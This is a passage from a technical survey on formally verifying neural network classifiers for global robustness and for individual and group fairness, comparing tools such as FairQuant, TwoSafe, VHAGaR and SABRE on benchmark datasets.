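A classifier whose answer depends on a continuous feature cannot be fair with a tolerance on every input. Take two women whose other features differ by at most ε, and a man whose other features exactly match those of one of the women. Fairness with a tolerance requires the man to get the same class as each woman, so both women must get the same class. The classifier is then globally robust among women. Any two women in a connected piece of the input space can be linked by steps of at most ε, so every woman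 in that piece gets the same class. The same argument applies to men.

Khedr and Shoukry trained networks on the Adult data, US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They divided the input space into regions by the values of the categorical features and measured the share of regions in which the verifier found no violation. With a tolerance on the numerical features, the share was 6.40% after ordinary training and 100% after training for fairness. If the numerical features can take any value in their ranges, the predictions of the network trained for fairness cannot depend on age or working hours, so it apparently predicts income from the categorical features alone. Its test accuracy was 82.34%, compared with 84.55% after ordinary training.

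In another test on the Adult data, with a tolerance of 0.07, Khedr and Shoukry report no violations around any training record but violations in about 43% of the regions. They conclude that checking only around known records can miss counterexamples far from those records. This is correct, but some of these counterexamples may only show where the decision boundary is. Proofs and violations with zero tolerance are better evidence about the sensitive attribute itself.

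### Group fairness needs a population

Group fairness compares average outcomes. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, define it as a limit ξ on the difference between two conditional probabilities:

|P(class = c | a = a₁) − P(class = c | a = a₂)| ≤ ξ for every class c and any two values a₁ and a₂.

In their example, the chance that a network predicts a high income may differ by at most 0.1 between men and women.

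These probabilities describe a population, so group fairness has no definite meaning until someone specifies the population. Suppose the 30 combinations in the hiring example are equally common among women and among men. The network then hires 28 of every 30 women and 22 of every 30 men, a gap of 0.2, which is twice the limit. If every real applicant has an interview score of at least 3, the network hires all of them and the gap is zero. The six violations of individual fairness remain in both cases, because they depend only on the network and its input space. Group fairness is also not a 2-safety property, because two decisions cannot disprove a statement about averages.

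Biswas and Rajan describe group fairness as an average-case condition and individual fairness as a worst-case one. They point out that a classifier can satisfy group fairness while discriminating equally against two groups. For example, a bank could lend to men whose income exceeds their debt and to women whose debt exceeds their income. If half of each group has more income than debt, the approval rates are equal, yet almost everyone would get a different decision if their recorded gender changed. Conversely, a classifier that ignores gender can have unequal approval rates if women and men in the population have different finances.

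Sun and colleagues check group fairness by running the network on sampled inputs until the estimated probabilities are accurate enough. This gives a statistical guarantee, not a proof about every input. Their method samples inputs uniformly unless someone supplies the actual distribution. A default result therefore describes a population in which every combination of features is equally common, which is not true of any real population.

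### What verifiers have found

Individual fairness does not depend on a population, so a verifier can in principle decide from the network alone whether it holds. Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks trained on the Adult, German Credit and Portuguese bank marketing datasets. Their tool divides the input space into regions and simplifies the network separately in each, mainly by removing neurons that cannot affect the output there. Within 30 minutes per network, it found violations in 19 of them. It reached no overall verdict on the other six and proved none fair. A general-purpose solver without these simplifications reached a verdict on only one network, even with 30 hours for each.

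Knowing only that a network is unfair on some inputs is not very informative. Fairify found 194 violating pairs in one German Credit network, but Kim and colleagues point out that the input space contains more than 435 trillion possible individuals. Their own tool, FairQuant, therefore calculates what share of the input space is provably fair.

FairQuant takes a region and computes separate bounds on the network's output for each value of the sensitive attribute. Every pair in the region is fair if both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, and a violation if they lie on opposite sides. Otherwise, the tool splits the region along the feature with the most influence on the output and repeats the check. For the hiring network, it first certifies the 12 pairs with interview scores of 4 or 5 (40% of the total), and then the six pairs with a score of 3. In total, 24 of the 30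 pairs (80%) are fair.

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven others, with up to 10,000 neurons, that they trained on the COMPAS dataset to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The dataset is named after a commercial risk-assessment tool that judges and parole officers use. FairQuant found violations in all 32 networks. Depending on the network, it certified between 19.12% and 99.80% of inputs as fair, and it took no more than about eight minutes on any network.

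The COMPAS networks have only six input features, and FairQuant decided every region, finding between 97% and 98.3% of the input space fair and the rest unfair. For the other 25 networks, it never found a region in which every pair was a violation, so everything outside the share certified as fair remained undecided. That share is a lower bound, because the tool stops splitting a small region once it has sampled one violation there, and the region may still contain many fair pairs.

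If ordinary training rarely produces a fair network, the network can be trained for fairness. Khedr and Shoukry's training objective includes a penalty based on the largest difference between the network's outputs for two inputs. The table gives their results for exact fairness, meaning no tolerance. The "certified" columns again show the share of categorical combinations without a violation.

| Data | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty |
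|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.77% | 97.86% | 84.55% | 82.33% |
| German Credit | 14.81% | 92.59% | 75.30% | 72.66% |
| COMPAS | 47.22% | 100% | 68.30% | 65.08% |
| Law School | 34.16% | 70.10% | 87.60% | 84.90% |

The gains are large and the losses in accuracy are small, but the penalty is crude. To make it computable, Khedr and Shoukry replace the difference in output between similar people with an upper bound on the difference between any two people. Reducing that bound to zero would make the network give everyone the same output. To check for this, they also report how often each network gives a positive answer. For exact fairness, that rate usually changed by only a few percentage points.

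Athavale and colleagues (2024) also apply their one-sided confidence threshold to fairness, requiring that changing the sensitive attribute not change any prediction made with confidence above the threshold. For a network trained on the German Credit data, they proved this for gender and for age at a threshold of 0.5, in about ten seconds each. This covers practically every applicant, because with only two classes the predicted one almost always has confidence above 0.5. The proof presumably uses zero tolerance on the numerical features, because any positive tolerance would also imply robustness, and their verifier found robustness violations in this network at low thresholds.

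Their COMPAS network did much worse. With gender as the sensitive attribute, the verifier returned counterexamples at every threshold tried. With ethnicity, it returned counterexamples at 0.5 and 0.99. It proved fairness only above 0.999, and that proof took nearly three hours.

The tool approximates the softmax function, and for this three-class network its confidence estimates can be off by up to about 0.17. A reported counterexample might therefore have a much lower confidence than the threshold. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on the counterexample for ethnicity, the confidence was 0.969, so the network is unfair at any threshold below that. It remains unknown whether the network is fair at thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999. The approximation causes more problems as the number of classes grows. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues reported that the older tool often produced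 spurious counterexamples in robustness tests and that their newer tool, TwoSafe, avoided them.

The proof for confidence above 0.999 may cover very few defendants. The 2024 paper doesn't report how many, but the network is only about 74% accurate, so its confidence would rarely be that high if it were well calibrated.

### What a certified share counts

FairQuant reports fairness as a percentage of the input space's volume. Kim and colleagues assume that every value of every feature is equally common, though they note that their method could use a more realistic distribution. Under the uniform assumption, a network could be "99.8% fair" even if most real applicants fall in the remaining 0.2%. Khedr and Shoukry's figures have a similar limitation, because a combination of categories that describes thousands of people counts the same as one that describes nobody.

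A high certified share can also indicate a poor classifier, because a program that always gives the same answer is perfectly fair. In the German Credit data, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so always answering "good" is right 70% of the time. The two German Credit networks with the highest certified shares in FairQuant's tests, 99.65% and 99.80%, were 70.67% and 69.33% accurate. These two networks may give almost everyone the same answer. The other three were between 72% and 76% accurate, and FairQuant certified only 33% to 58% of their input space. In Khedr and Shoukry's tests on the same data, the strongest penalty produced a certified share of 100% and an accuracy of 66.33%.

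Mohammadi and colleagues instead start from real people's records. For each record in a test set, they hold the non-sensitive features fixed and search for a change in the sensitive ones that alters the prediction. Such a change existed for about 30% of the test records in the German Credit data, 89% in a newer version of the Adult data and 41% in the Law School data. These figures are not directly comparable with FairQuant's, because the networks are different and several sensitive attributes can change at once. In the newer Adult data, age, race, sex, marital status and native country all count as sensitive. Still, the figures are strong evidence that violations are not confined to inputs far from real data.

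Mohammadi and colleagues also describe a way to guarantee fairness without retraining. For each person, their method runs the classifier with every combination of sensitive attributes and returns the most common class. Everyone with the same non-sensitive features then gets the same class. This changed about 9% of predictions in the German data, 18% in the Law School data and 24% in the Adult data.

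A classifier that never receives the sensitive attributes passes the exact test by construction, but other features may still reveal those attributes. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a postal code for a mostly African-American neighbourhood. A network can rely heavily on postal codes and still have a valid proof of exact fairness with respect to race, because the proof only rules out direct use of race.

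Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues also propose a measure that takes account of how common each record is. Their weighted symmetric difference for women and men is equivalent to

P(accepted as a woman, rejected as a man | woman) + P(accepted as a man, rejected as a woman | man).

In the hiring example, it is 0.2 if all combinations are equally common and 0 if every applicant has an interview score of at least 3. The weighting is meant to discount different treatment of unrealistic records.

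They compared this measure with an unweighted one that uses only volume. In 11 of 16 trials, the same model had the lowest unfairness on both measures. They consider volume a suitable substitute when no distribution is available, but choosing by volume alone would have picked the wrong model in the other five trials. The computation needed for the weighted measure also grows quickly. With 11 continuous features and ten intervals for each, it has to cover 10¹¹ cells.

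### Records that cannot exist

The Adult data contain a column for sex and another for a person's relationship to the rest of the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife". If a verifier changes only the sex in a married woman's record, the result is a male "wife". The fairness definition treats the original and changed records as a normal pair to compare, because all the other columns match.

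Changing only the age can turn a 60-year-old with thirty years in one job into a 19-year-old with the same thirty years, which is impossible. A less extreme change can produce a 25-year-old with the savings, job history and family of a typical 55-year-old. Such a person may exist, but most people wouldn't describe them as "the same applicant, only younger".

Starting from real records doesn't rule out impossible counterexamples. Mohammadi and colleagues start from real records during training to avoid examples unlike the data, but they still change the sensitive columns while keeping the others fixed, so the changed record in each pair may be impossible. The measure by Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues has the same problem. It weights each record by how common it is before the change, so it fully counts a married woman whom the network would reject as a male "wife".

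*Latent Imitator* (2023), by Xiao and colleagues, instead uses a generative model of real records to search for natural-looking cases of individual discrimination. It is a testing method, so it can find violations but cannot prove that there are none. If a search produces a realistic record and then changes only the sensitive column, the altered copy can still be impossible.

### The causal alternative

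Other features may depend on the sensitive attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva, 2017) proposed a definition that accounts for this. A classifier is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have had the same distribution had the person's sensitive attribute been different and everything that depends on it changed accordingly.

Working this out requires a causal model, which specifies how each feature arises from other features and from unobserved background factors. Suppose, very simply, that

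years in present job = u × (age − 18),

where u is the share of adult life that a person has spent with their current employer. A 60-year-old with 30 years in the job has u = 30/42, or about 0.71. Keeping u fixed and setting the age to 19 gives about 0.7 years in the job. The comparison is now between a 60-year-old with 30 years of service and a 19-year-old with eight or nine months, and both could exist.

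A classifier can pass either kind of test and fail the other. A bank that ignores age and lends to anyone with at least two years in their job passes the exact attribute test. But it is not counterfactually fair under this model, because it accepts the 60-year-old and would reject the same person at 19. If the bank instead lends to anyone who has spent at least half of their adult life with their current employer, its decision depends only on u, so it is counterfactually fair. However, it violates the exact attribute test, because it accepts a 24-year-old with five years in the job and rejects a 60-year-old with five years.

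Kim and colleagues describe their exact condition as a non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness. This description is accurate only if the sensitive attribute affects no other feature, because changing that one column then gives the correct counterfactual record. Changing age alone does not give the correct record if another feature is years in a job, and neither does changing sex alone if the record lists the person as a "wife".

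Finding the right causal model is difficult. In a different model, years in a job might equal the time since a person last wanted to change employers, limited by the length of their adult life. Suppose a 30-year-old has six years in the job. At 60, the same person would have 21 years in the job under the first model but still six under the second. The record is compatible with both models, so it cannot determine which comparison is right. A verifier could check pairs built from either model, but its certificate would be only as reliable as that model's causal assumptions.

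### What an impossible pair can still reveal

A defender of the simpler test can reply that impossible pairs are still informative. If changing only the sex column changes the prediction, the network uses that column, whether or not the people in the pair could exist. Such a pair is therefore enough to show a problem if the goal is to rule out all direct use of the attribute.

The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that the network disadvantages anyone. Suppose a table contains only husbands, all recorded as male, and wives, all recorded as female. A network adds two points to a person's score for being recorded as female and subtracts two for being recorded as a wife. These adjustments cancel, so husbands and wives with the same finances get the same score. Changing a wife's recorded sex to male removes the two added points and may lead to a rejection. The network therefore fails the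 fairness test, even though it treats real husbands and wives equally.

A second network ignores the sex column and subtracts two points for being a wife. It passes the test for sex perfectly, yet every wife gets a lower score than a husband with the same finances. Because the two columns always change together in the training data, the data cannot determine how the first network should divide its weight between them. Its output for a male "wife" may therefore be an accident of training.

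An impossible pair is more useful as a lead to a realistic one. If the first network also handles unmarried applicants, its two extra points for women no longer cancel out, and a single woman may get a loan when a single man with the same finances does not, a pair that could exist. In a more complicated network, the effect of the sex column may vary from one region of the input space to another, so an investigator would have to search for a realistic pair separately.

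## How a verifier checks every pair of inputs

Global robustness and global fairness are conditions on two runs of the same network, but most verifiers analyse one run at a time. The usual solution is to treat two copies of the network as one larger network whose single input is the pair of original inputs. A condition on pairs then becomes a condition on single inputs to the larger network, so existing tools can in principle check it. The larger network is much harder to verify than the original, and the methods below differ mainly in how they make it easier.

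### The product network

In 2024 Athavale and colleagues built a check for every pair of inputs by duplicating every variable in the network, so that one copy computes f(x) and the other computes f(x′) with the same weights. This technique is called self-composition, and the combined network is called the product network. Athavale and colleagues then added a constraint that links the two inputs as the definition of robustness or fairness requires.

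Finally, they ask a solver to find a violation, which is a set of values for all the variables such that the inputs are linked, the confidence at x is above κ, and the two classes differ. If the solver finds such values, they contain the counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the property holds for every pair.

For the loan classifier, the plain robustness query with ε = 0.1 is

|x₁ − x₁′| ≤ 0.1, |x₂ − x₂′| ≤ 0.1, x₁ > x₂, x₁′ < x₂′.

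The applicants at (0.52, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.52) satisfy all four conditions, so the property fails. A confidence threshold of 0.75 replaces x₁ > x₂ with 4(x₁ − x₂) > ln 3, so income must exceed debt by more than about 0.275. The second applicant's income can be at most 0.1 lower and their debt at most 0.1 higher, so their income still exceeds their debt by more than about 0.075. This contradicts x₁′ < x₂′, so no pair satisfies all four conditions with the threshold in place. The query with the classes swapped has no solution for the same reason, which completes the proof of one-sided robustness.

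### Why two copies are so much harder than one

The loan classifier is easy to check because its scores are just weighted sums. In most networks that verifiers handle, each neuron in the middle layers computes a weighted sum t and outputs max(0, t), a function called ReLU. A ReLU is either "on", and passes t unchanged, or "off", and outputs 0. If the state of every ReLU were fixed, the network would reduce to weighted sums, and standard linear programming could answer the query quickly.

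A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The product network has twice as many ReLUs and therefore up to 2²ⁿ combinations, the square of the original number. For n = 15, the maximum rises from about 33,000 to about a billion. Many combinations never occur, and solvers can discard large groups of them at once, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that the exponent in the worst-case running time still doubles.

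Deciding plain global robustness is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so we can't expect a cleverer search to remove the difficulty altogether. The proof can reuse the earlier translation from logical formulas to networks, which gives a network that answers "yes" at some input exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Adding a new variable to the formula, and requiring it to be true, ensures that the network also answers "no" somewhere. On a box, plain global robustness holds only if the network gives the same answer everywhere, so this network is robust exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A verifier that could always decide plain global robustness could therefore decide whether any such formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

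### Constraint solving and the softmax function

The 2024 method passes its queries to Marabou, a solver for linear constraints combined with functions such as ReLU and max. Marabou keeps a trial value for every variable and adjusts these values to repair violated constraints. It is complete for networks made of these functions. However, a confidence threshold requires softmax, and Marabou cannot represent the exponentials in softmax, so Athavale and colleagues replace it with an approximation made of straight lines.

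They begin by rewriting the softmax value of the winning class i as

softmax(z)ᵢ = Sig(zᵢ − log Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(zⱼ)), where Sig(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Sig is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The logarithm is at least the highest rival score and at most that score plus log(n − 1), where n is the number of classes. It reaches the upper limit when all the rivals tie. If m is the margin between the winning score and the highest rival, then

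Sig(m − log(n − 1)) ≤ softmax(z)ᵢ ≤ Sig(m).

The 2024 paper prints the lower bound with + log(n − 1), but the sign should be minus. If three classes have equal scores, m is 0 and each softmax value is 1/3. Subtracting log 2 gives exactly 1/3, but adding it gives 2/3, which is too large to be a lower bound. The algebra in the paper's appendix is consistent with the minus sign, so the mistake doesn't affect the error formula below.

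The sigmoid is still a curve, so they replace it with straight segments that are never off by more than a chosen δ. With δ = 0.005, this takes 35 segments. They prove that the total error in the confidence is at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ.

Ignoring δ, this is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues gives 0.40 for five classes, which doesn't match the formula. To certify a three-class network at a threshold of 0.999, Athavale and colleagues run the check at about 0.828. With ten classes, even a threshold of 1 would drop below 0.5, too low for their soundness proof, which requires an approximate confidence above 0.5. They describe the method as limited to networks with two to five outputs.

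Subtracting the same amount at every threshold corrects more than necessary at high thresholds. With three classes, the two sigmoid bounds are furthest apart at about 0.41 and 0.59, but when the upper bound is 0.99, the lower bound is 0.98. A correction that depended on the margin could therefore be much smaller at high thresholds, which matter most.

The method is fast on small networks. It proved robustness for the Adult, Law School and COMPAS networks in 50 seconds or less per query. Athavale and colleagues found the lowest threshold they could certify for the German Credit network by repeatedly halving the range of candidate thresholds, which took 45 seconds in total. They describe their networks as having up to 50 neurons, but the count in the 2026 paper is at most 15 ReLUs, perhaps because it leaves out the input and output neurons.

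### Mixed-integer optimisation

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also use two copies of the network, but look for a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest margin above which no permitted alteration changes the class. It expresses the search as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

Each ReLU gets one such variable, a, which acts as a switch. Suppose the ReLU's input t is known to lie between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. Then its output y equals max(0, t) exactly when

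y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ t − l(1 − a)

for one of the two values of a. Setting a = 1 forces y = t, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The two copies need two switches for every ReLU, unless its input is known never to change sign.

The optimiser then searches for the largest margin at which an alteration can still overturn the prediction. Each overturned prediction it finds gives a lower bound on that margin, and ruling out part of the search space can reduce the upper bound. A user who stops the search early can still use the upper bound as a safe margin.

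VHAGaR saves time by using one switch for a neuron in both copies of the image when the alteration doesn't affect that neuron's output. For example, if the alteration blackens one corner, a neuron that receives none of the blackened pixels has the same output for both copies. In a small example with six ReLUs, this removes three of the twelve switches. VHAGaR also runs a quick search from 10,000 starting images for overturned predictions with large margins, which gives the optimiser a good lower bound at the start. With both additions, it was 78.6 times faster than the optimiser alone.

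Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons, limiting each search to three hours. The gap between the lower and upper bounds averaged 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, which they ran repeatedly with different margins.

Alterations that affect only part of the image were usually easier to check. On a digit classifier with 550 neurons, VHAGaR took 1.2 minutes on average to find the safe margin for blackening a 9-by-9 square near the centre. When every pixel could change by up to 0.05, it reached the three-hour limit and had only narrowed the safe margin to between 23% and 44% of the largest margin the network gives any input.

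Even an exact answer may be of little use for real images. For the 9-by-9 square, the safe margin averaged 36% of the largest possible margin, but the largest margin among images in the dataset averaged only 30%, so the guarantee would typically cover none of those images. For a 5-by-5 square in the corner, the safe margin was only 9%, so the guarantee could cover many ordinary digits.

### Tracking the difference between the runs

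Two nearby inputs usually produce similar values throughout a network, but a verifier that approximates the two runs separately loses much of this information. Suppose the inputs to the same ReLU in the two runs lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.2. The outputs also differ by at most 0.2, because a ReLU never increases a difference. A common approximation places the output for an input t between 0.5t and 0.5t + 0.5. Applying it separately to each run allows the outputs to differ by as much as 0.6, and later layers can make this error much larger.

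TwoSafe, the 2026 tool by Athavale and colleagues, therefore bounds both values at every neuron and the difference between the two runs. It represents these quantities as zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of "noise terms" that can take any value from −1 to 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 is 0.5 + 0.5p, where p is a noise term. Values can share noise terms, so the method can track how they vary together. Weighted sums of zonotopes are exact, while a ReLU that could be on or off adds a new noise term for the approximation error.

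The calculation starts from a description of the two inputs. Athavale and colleagues illustrate how to choose one using a single feature between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1. The description should include every pair of values within 0.1 of each other and no other pairs. The table shows four simpler attempts and the description they use, where p, q and r are noise terms.

| Approach | x | x′ | Tracked difference | Result |
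|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared term | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.1q | Unsound, because x always equals x′ |
| Separate terms | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5q | 0.5p − 0.5q | Loose, because the difference can reach 1 |
| Separate terms and difference | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5q | 0.1r | Loose, because the difference is unrelated to x and x′ |
| Added change | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5p + 0.1q | −0.1q | Loose, because x′ can leave the input space |
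| TwoSafe | 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q | 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05r | 0.05q − 0.05r | Exact |

With a shared term, the verifier would compare each input only with itself. It would miss the pair 0 and 0.1, and could wrongly certify a fragile network as robust. With completely separate terms, it would check that pair but also the pair 0 and 1, which are ten times the allowed distance apart.

Giving the difference its own term limits it to 0.1 but loses its connection to the inputs, which matters because the calculation for a ReLU combines the difference with the values themselves. For example, the difference minus half of x could appear to range from −0.6 to 0.1, when its true range is −0.55 to 0.05.

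Adding a change of up to 0.1 to x makes x′ range from −0.1 to 1.1. The verifier could then report the pair 0 and −0.1 as a violation, although −0.1 is not a permitted input. Reducing 0.5p to 0.4p in both formulas would keep x′ between 0 and 1, but x would cover only 0.1 to 0.9, making the check unsound.

In TwoSafe's version, p chooses a shared base point between 0.05 and 0.95, and q and r move the two inputs up to 0.05 away from it. For example, p = −1, q = −1 and r = 1 give the pair 0 and 0.1. The computed range of the difference minus half of x is now exact. Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that this description always includes exactly the permitted pairs.

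### From differences to a proof

At the output, TwoSafe checks each pair of different classes that the two runs could give. It uses linear programming to test whether the bounds allow each run to predict its class with enough confidence. Softmax confidence is at most Sig(m), where m is the margin, so a confidence above τ requires a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)). TwoSafe therefore tests the margin instead of the confidence.

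Every confident input passes this test, but some less confident ones do too. With five classes and τ = 0.9, an input with a confidence of 0.70 can pass. A proof therefore covers slightly more inputs than necessary. TwoSafe runs the real network on any apparent violation and reports only genuine ones.

If the tool finds neither a proof nor a genuine violation, it splits the region in two and tries again. TwoSafe splits the range of a noise term, p. Splitting the range of both inputs at 0.5 instead would be unsound, because the pair 0.49 and 0.51 would be in neither half. If TwoSafe splits p at 0, both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55 in one half and between 0.45 and 1 in the other, and this overlap ensures that no permitted pair is lost.

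Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe with a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The activity-recognition network, HAR, has 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs. The LHC network, which classifies particles at the CERN laboratory, has 16 inputs and 80 ReLUs. The ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. The table gives the time for each proof, and a dash means they report no test.

| Network and ε | Property | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.8 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.99 |
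|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC, 0.001 | One-sided | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | 0.7 s | 2.4 s |
| LHC, 0.001 | Two-sided | Timeout | Timeout | 58 s | 38 s | 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu, 0.001 | One-sided | Timeout | 6,742 s | – | – | 182 s |
| ACAS Xu, 0.001 | Two-sided | 6,914 s | 6,355 s | – | – | 146 s |
| HAR, 0.001 | One-sided | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 2.4 s |
| HAR, 0.001 | Two-sided | 11 s | 12 s | 10 s | 10 s | 6.3 s |
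| HAR, 0.01 | One-sided | Out of memory | Out of memory | Timeout | Timeout | 2.5 s |
| HAR, 0.01 | Two-sided | Violation, 11 s | Timeout | Timeout | 11 s | 7.2 s |

TwoSafe is a large improvement over the 2024 method, which ran out of memory in every HAR test and never produced a proof on ACAS Xu. TwoSafe's HAR proofs needed no splitting, even though they cover the whole 561-dimensional input box.

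The tolerances are small, however. HAR's inputs run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.001 allows each sensor reading to change by only 0.05% of its range. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the one-sided property only at the highest threshold. The other four tests of that property were inconclusive.

Higher thresholds usually make the proofs easier because they exclude more of the input space. For the two-sided property on ACAS Xu, TwoSafe needed 168,798 splits at a threshold of 0.6 and 2,838 at 0.99. The ACAS Xu proofs cover only part of the network's input space, because the tested box restricts three of the five inputs to narrow ranges.

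### Splitting on differences

In August 2026 Fukuda and colleagues presented SABRE, which also tracks differences between the two runs but splits the problem differently. It checks the bounded-score property rather than whether the class changes. When its bounds on the output difference are too loose, it divides the problem into cases (branch and bound).

Most branch-and-bound verifiers split on whether a single ReLU is on or off. SABRE instead splits on which of the two runs has the larger input to a given ReLU. Let Δx be the difference between a ReLU's inputs in the two runs, and Δy the difference between its outputs. If Δx ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, SABRE's initial straight-line bounds allow Δy to be as large as 0.05 even when Δx is 0, which is impossible because equal inputs give equal outputs.

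After the split, the bounds become 0 ≤ Δy ≤ Δx when Δx ≥ 0 and Δx ≤ Δy ≤ 0 when Δx ≤ 0. Both correctly give Δy = 0 when Δx is 0. In a tiny example network, splitting on one ReLU's state bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the difference narrowed this to between −0.067 and 0.15.

A positive Δx doesn't determine whether either ReLU is on, so some approximation remains even after SABRE has split on every difference. The method is therefore incomplete, as Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge.

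They tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. RaVeN, an earlier tool without splitting, settled 115. SABRE settled another 204, leaving about 61% unsolved. Two versions that split on single ReLUs settled 93 and 98 more than RaVeN.

On the network for small colour photographs, SABRE settled 23 extra problems, while the two single-ReLU splitting methods settled 28 and 31. SABRE fell behind mainly at the smallest tolerance, 1/256 of the brightness range, where it settled 5 and the others settled 16 each. At 3/256, it settled 8 and the others 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting on differences helps less when the differences are already small, and that this network has unusually many ReLUs whose state is uncertain. They suggest combining both kinds of split, but have not yet worked out when to switch between them.

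### Why the number of neurons is a poor measure of scale

SABRE's largest test network has 9,518 neurons, far more than any that TwoSafe handled, but the comparison is misleading because SABRE's image tests cover only pairs within a small box around one chosen image. No pixel can differ from that image by more than 12/256 (about 5%) of the brightness range. The tests compare pairs of inputs, as global robustness requires, but over a region more typical of local robustness. Only the ACAS Xu tests use the wider operating ranges from the original benchmark.

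A smaller region is easier to verify because more ReLUs stay on or off throughout it, and those need no approximation or splitting. Fukuda and colleagues measured this on 45 problems, using networks with 2,068 ReLUs. When they allowed an eighth of the input features to vary, the state of only 17 ReLUs was uncertain on average, and SABRE settled 41 of the problems. When all the features could vary, the average rose to 406 and SABRE settled 24.

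Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. TwoSafe proved robustness for HAR, which has 500 ReLUs, in under three seconds, but took almost two hours for ACAS Xu, which has 300, at a threshold of 0.7. HAR's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. ACAS Xu also has more layers than the other networks in those tests, and approximation errors can grow from layer to layer. The HAR result is therefore weak evidence that TwoSafe could handle an ordinary network with 500 ReLUs. For networks that these tools can't handle, researchers can sample inputs and get a statistical guarantee instead of a proof about every pair.

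## Why verifiers find counterexamples away from real data

A global robustness query for the loan classifier limits the distance between two applicants and sets inequalities between their scores. It places no condition on how likely the applicants are, so a verifier may return any pair in the box that satisfies the query, including two people who could not exist.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) demonstrated this effect on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits. They used the solver Marabou to look for an image that a network assigns to a given class with low confidence. (They measured confidence as roughly the winning score minus the average of the others, not as a softmax probability.) The solver often returned random noise, and they found no counterexample that looked close to the original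 data. They then required that an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce digits, be able to reconstruct the image closely. They described the resulting counterexamples as "substantially more meaningful".

Only a few of these images were published, so the comparison is only illustrative. The noise images also show that a property that is reasonable for digits can be wrong for the rest of the box. Most users would want a network to have low confidence about static, so these "violations" are sensible behavior.

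### Almost all of the box is empty

The missing condition allows verifiers to return noise as a counterexample, but it does not explain why they return it so often. One reason is that the ε-boxes around known images fill almost none of the input space. With ε = 0.1, the boxes around all 60,000 of MNIST's 784-pixel training images together cover less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of it.

This is not the probability that a counterexample is realistic, because a verifier does not pick its points at random. If every violation lay close to a training image, a correct verifier could only return points close to training images, however small that region was. The volume argument therefore matters only if violations also exist elsewhere in the box.

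Verifiers checking plain global robustness find counterexamples away from real data because violations lie along the decision boundary, which runs through the whole box. In the loan example, the boundary is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If real applicants have incomes and debts only between 0.4 and 0.7, they cover 9% of the box and 30% of the boundary. If we add 782 features that the classifier ignores, and real values of each occupy 30% of its range, the boundary is still wherever income equals debt, but realistic inputs make up only 0.3⁷⁸³ of it, which is less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁹. Real features are rarely so independent, but each added feature can shrink the realistic part of the boundary in the same way.

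### What training leaves undetermined

Training adjusts a network to give the right answers on the training examples. It influences the answers on other inputs much less, and in some directions of the input space it doesn't influence them at all.

The clearest case is a pixel that is black in every training image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) point out in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, has such pixels in the background. If black is stored as 0, such a pixel adds nothing to any score during training. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight on this pixel keeps its random initial value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it.

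The same can happen with a column in a table. Suppose the loan classifier has a third feature x₃, which is 0 for every applicant in the training data, and a leftover weight of −3 in the "good" score:

good = 4x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃, bad = 5x₂.

The training and test data cannot reveal this weight, but a verifier can set x₃ to any value in the box. With income 0.60 and debt 0.35, the "good" score is 1.85 at x₃ = 0.3 and 1.55 at x₃ = 0.4, while the "bad" score stays at 1.75. The classifier therefore labels the first input "good" and the second "bad". The inputs are 0.1 apart, so they violate global robustness for ε = 0.1, although the data contains no applicant like either of them.

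More often, the data vary slightly in a direction, so training gets a weak signal there rather than none. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) uses the variance of features to distinguish on-manifold from off-manifold directions. It links adversarial vulnerability to classes that are hard to separate on the manifold and to ill-conditioning. Ill-conditioning arises when some features vary far more than others, and it slows learning along the features that vary least.

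Inputs in much of the box have no correct label for a classifier to learn. For example, a digit classifier has to assign one of ten digits to an image of static, even though none is correct.

### Solutions at the corners

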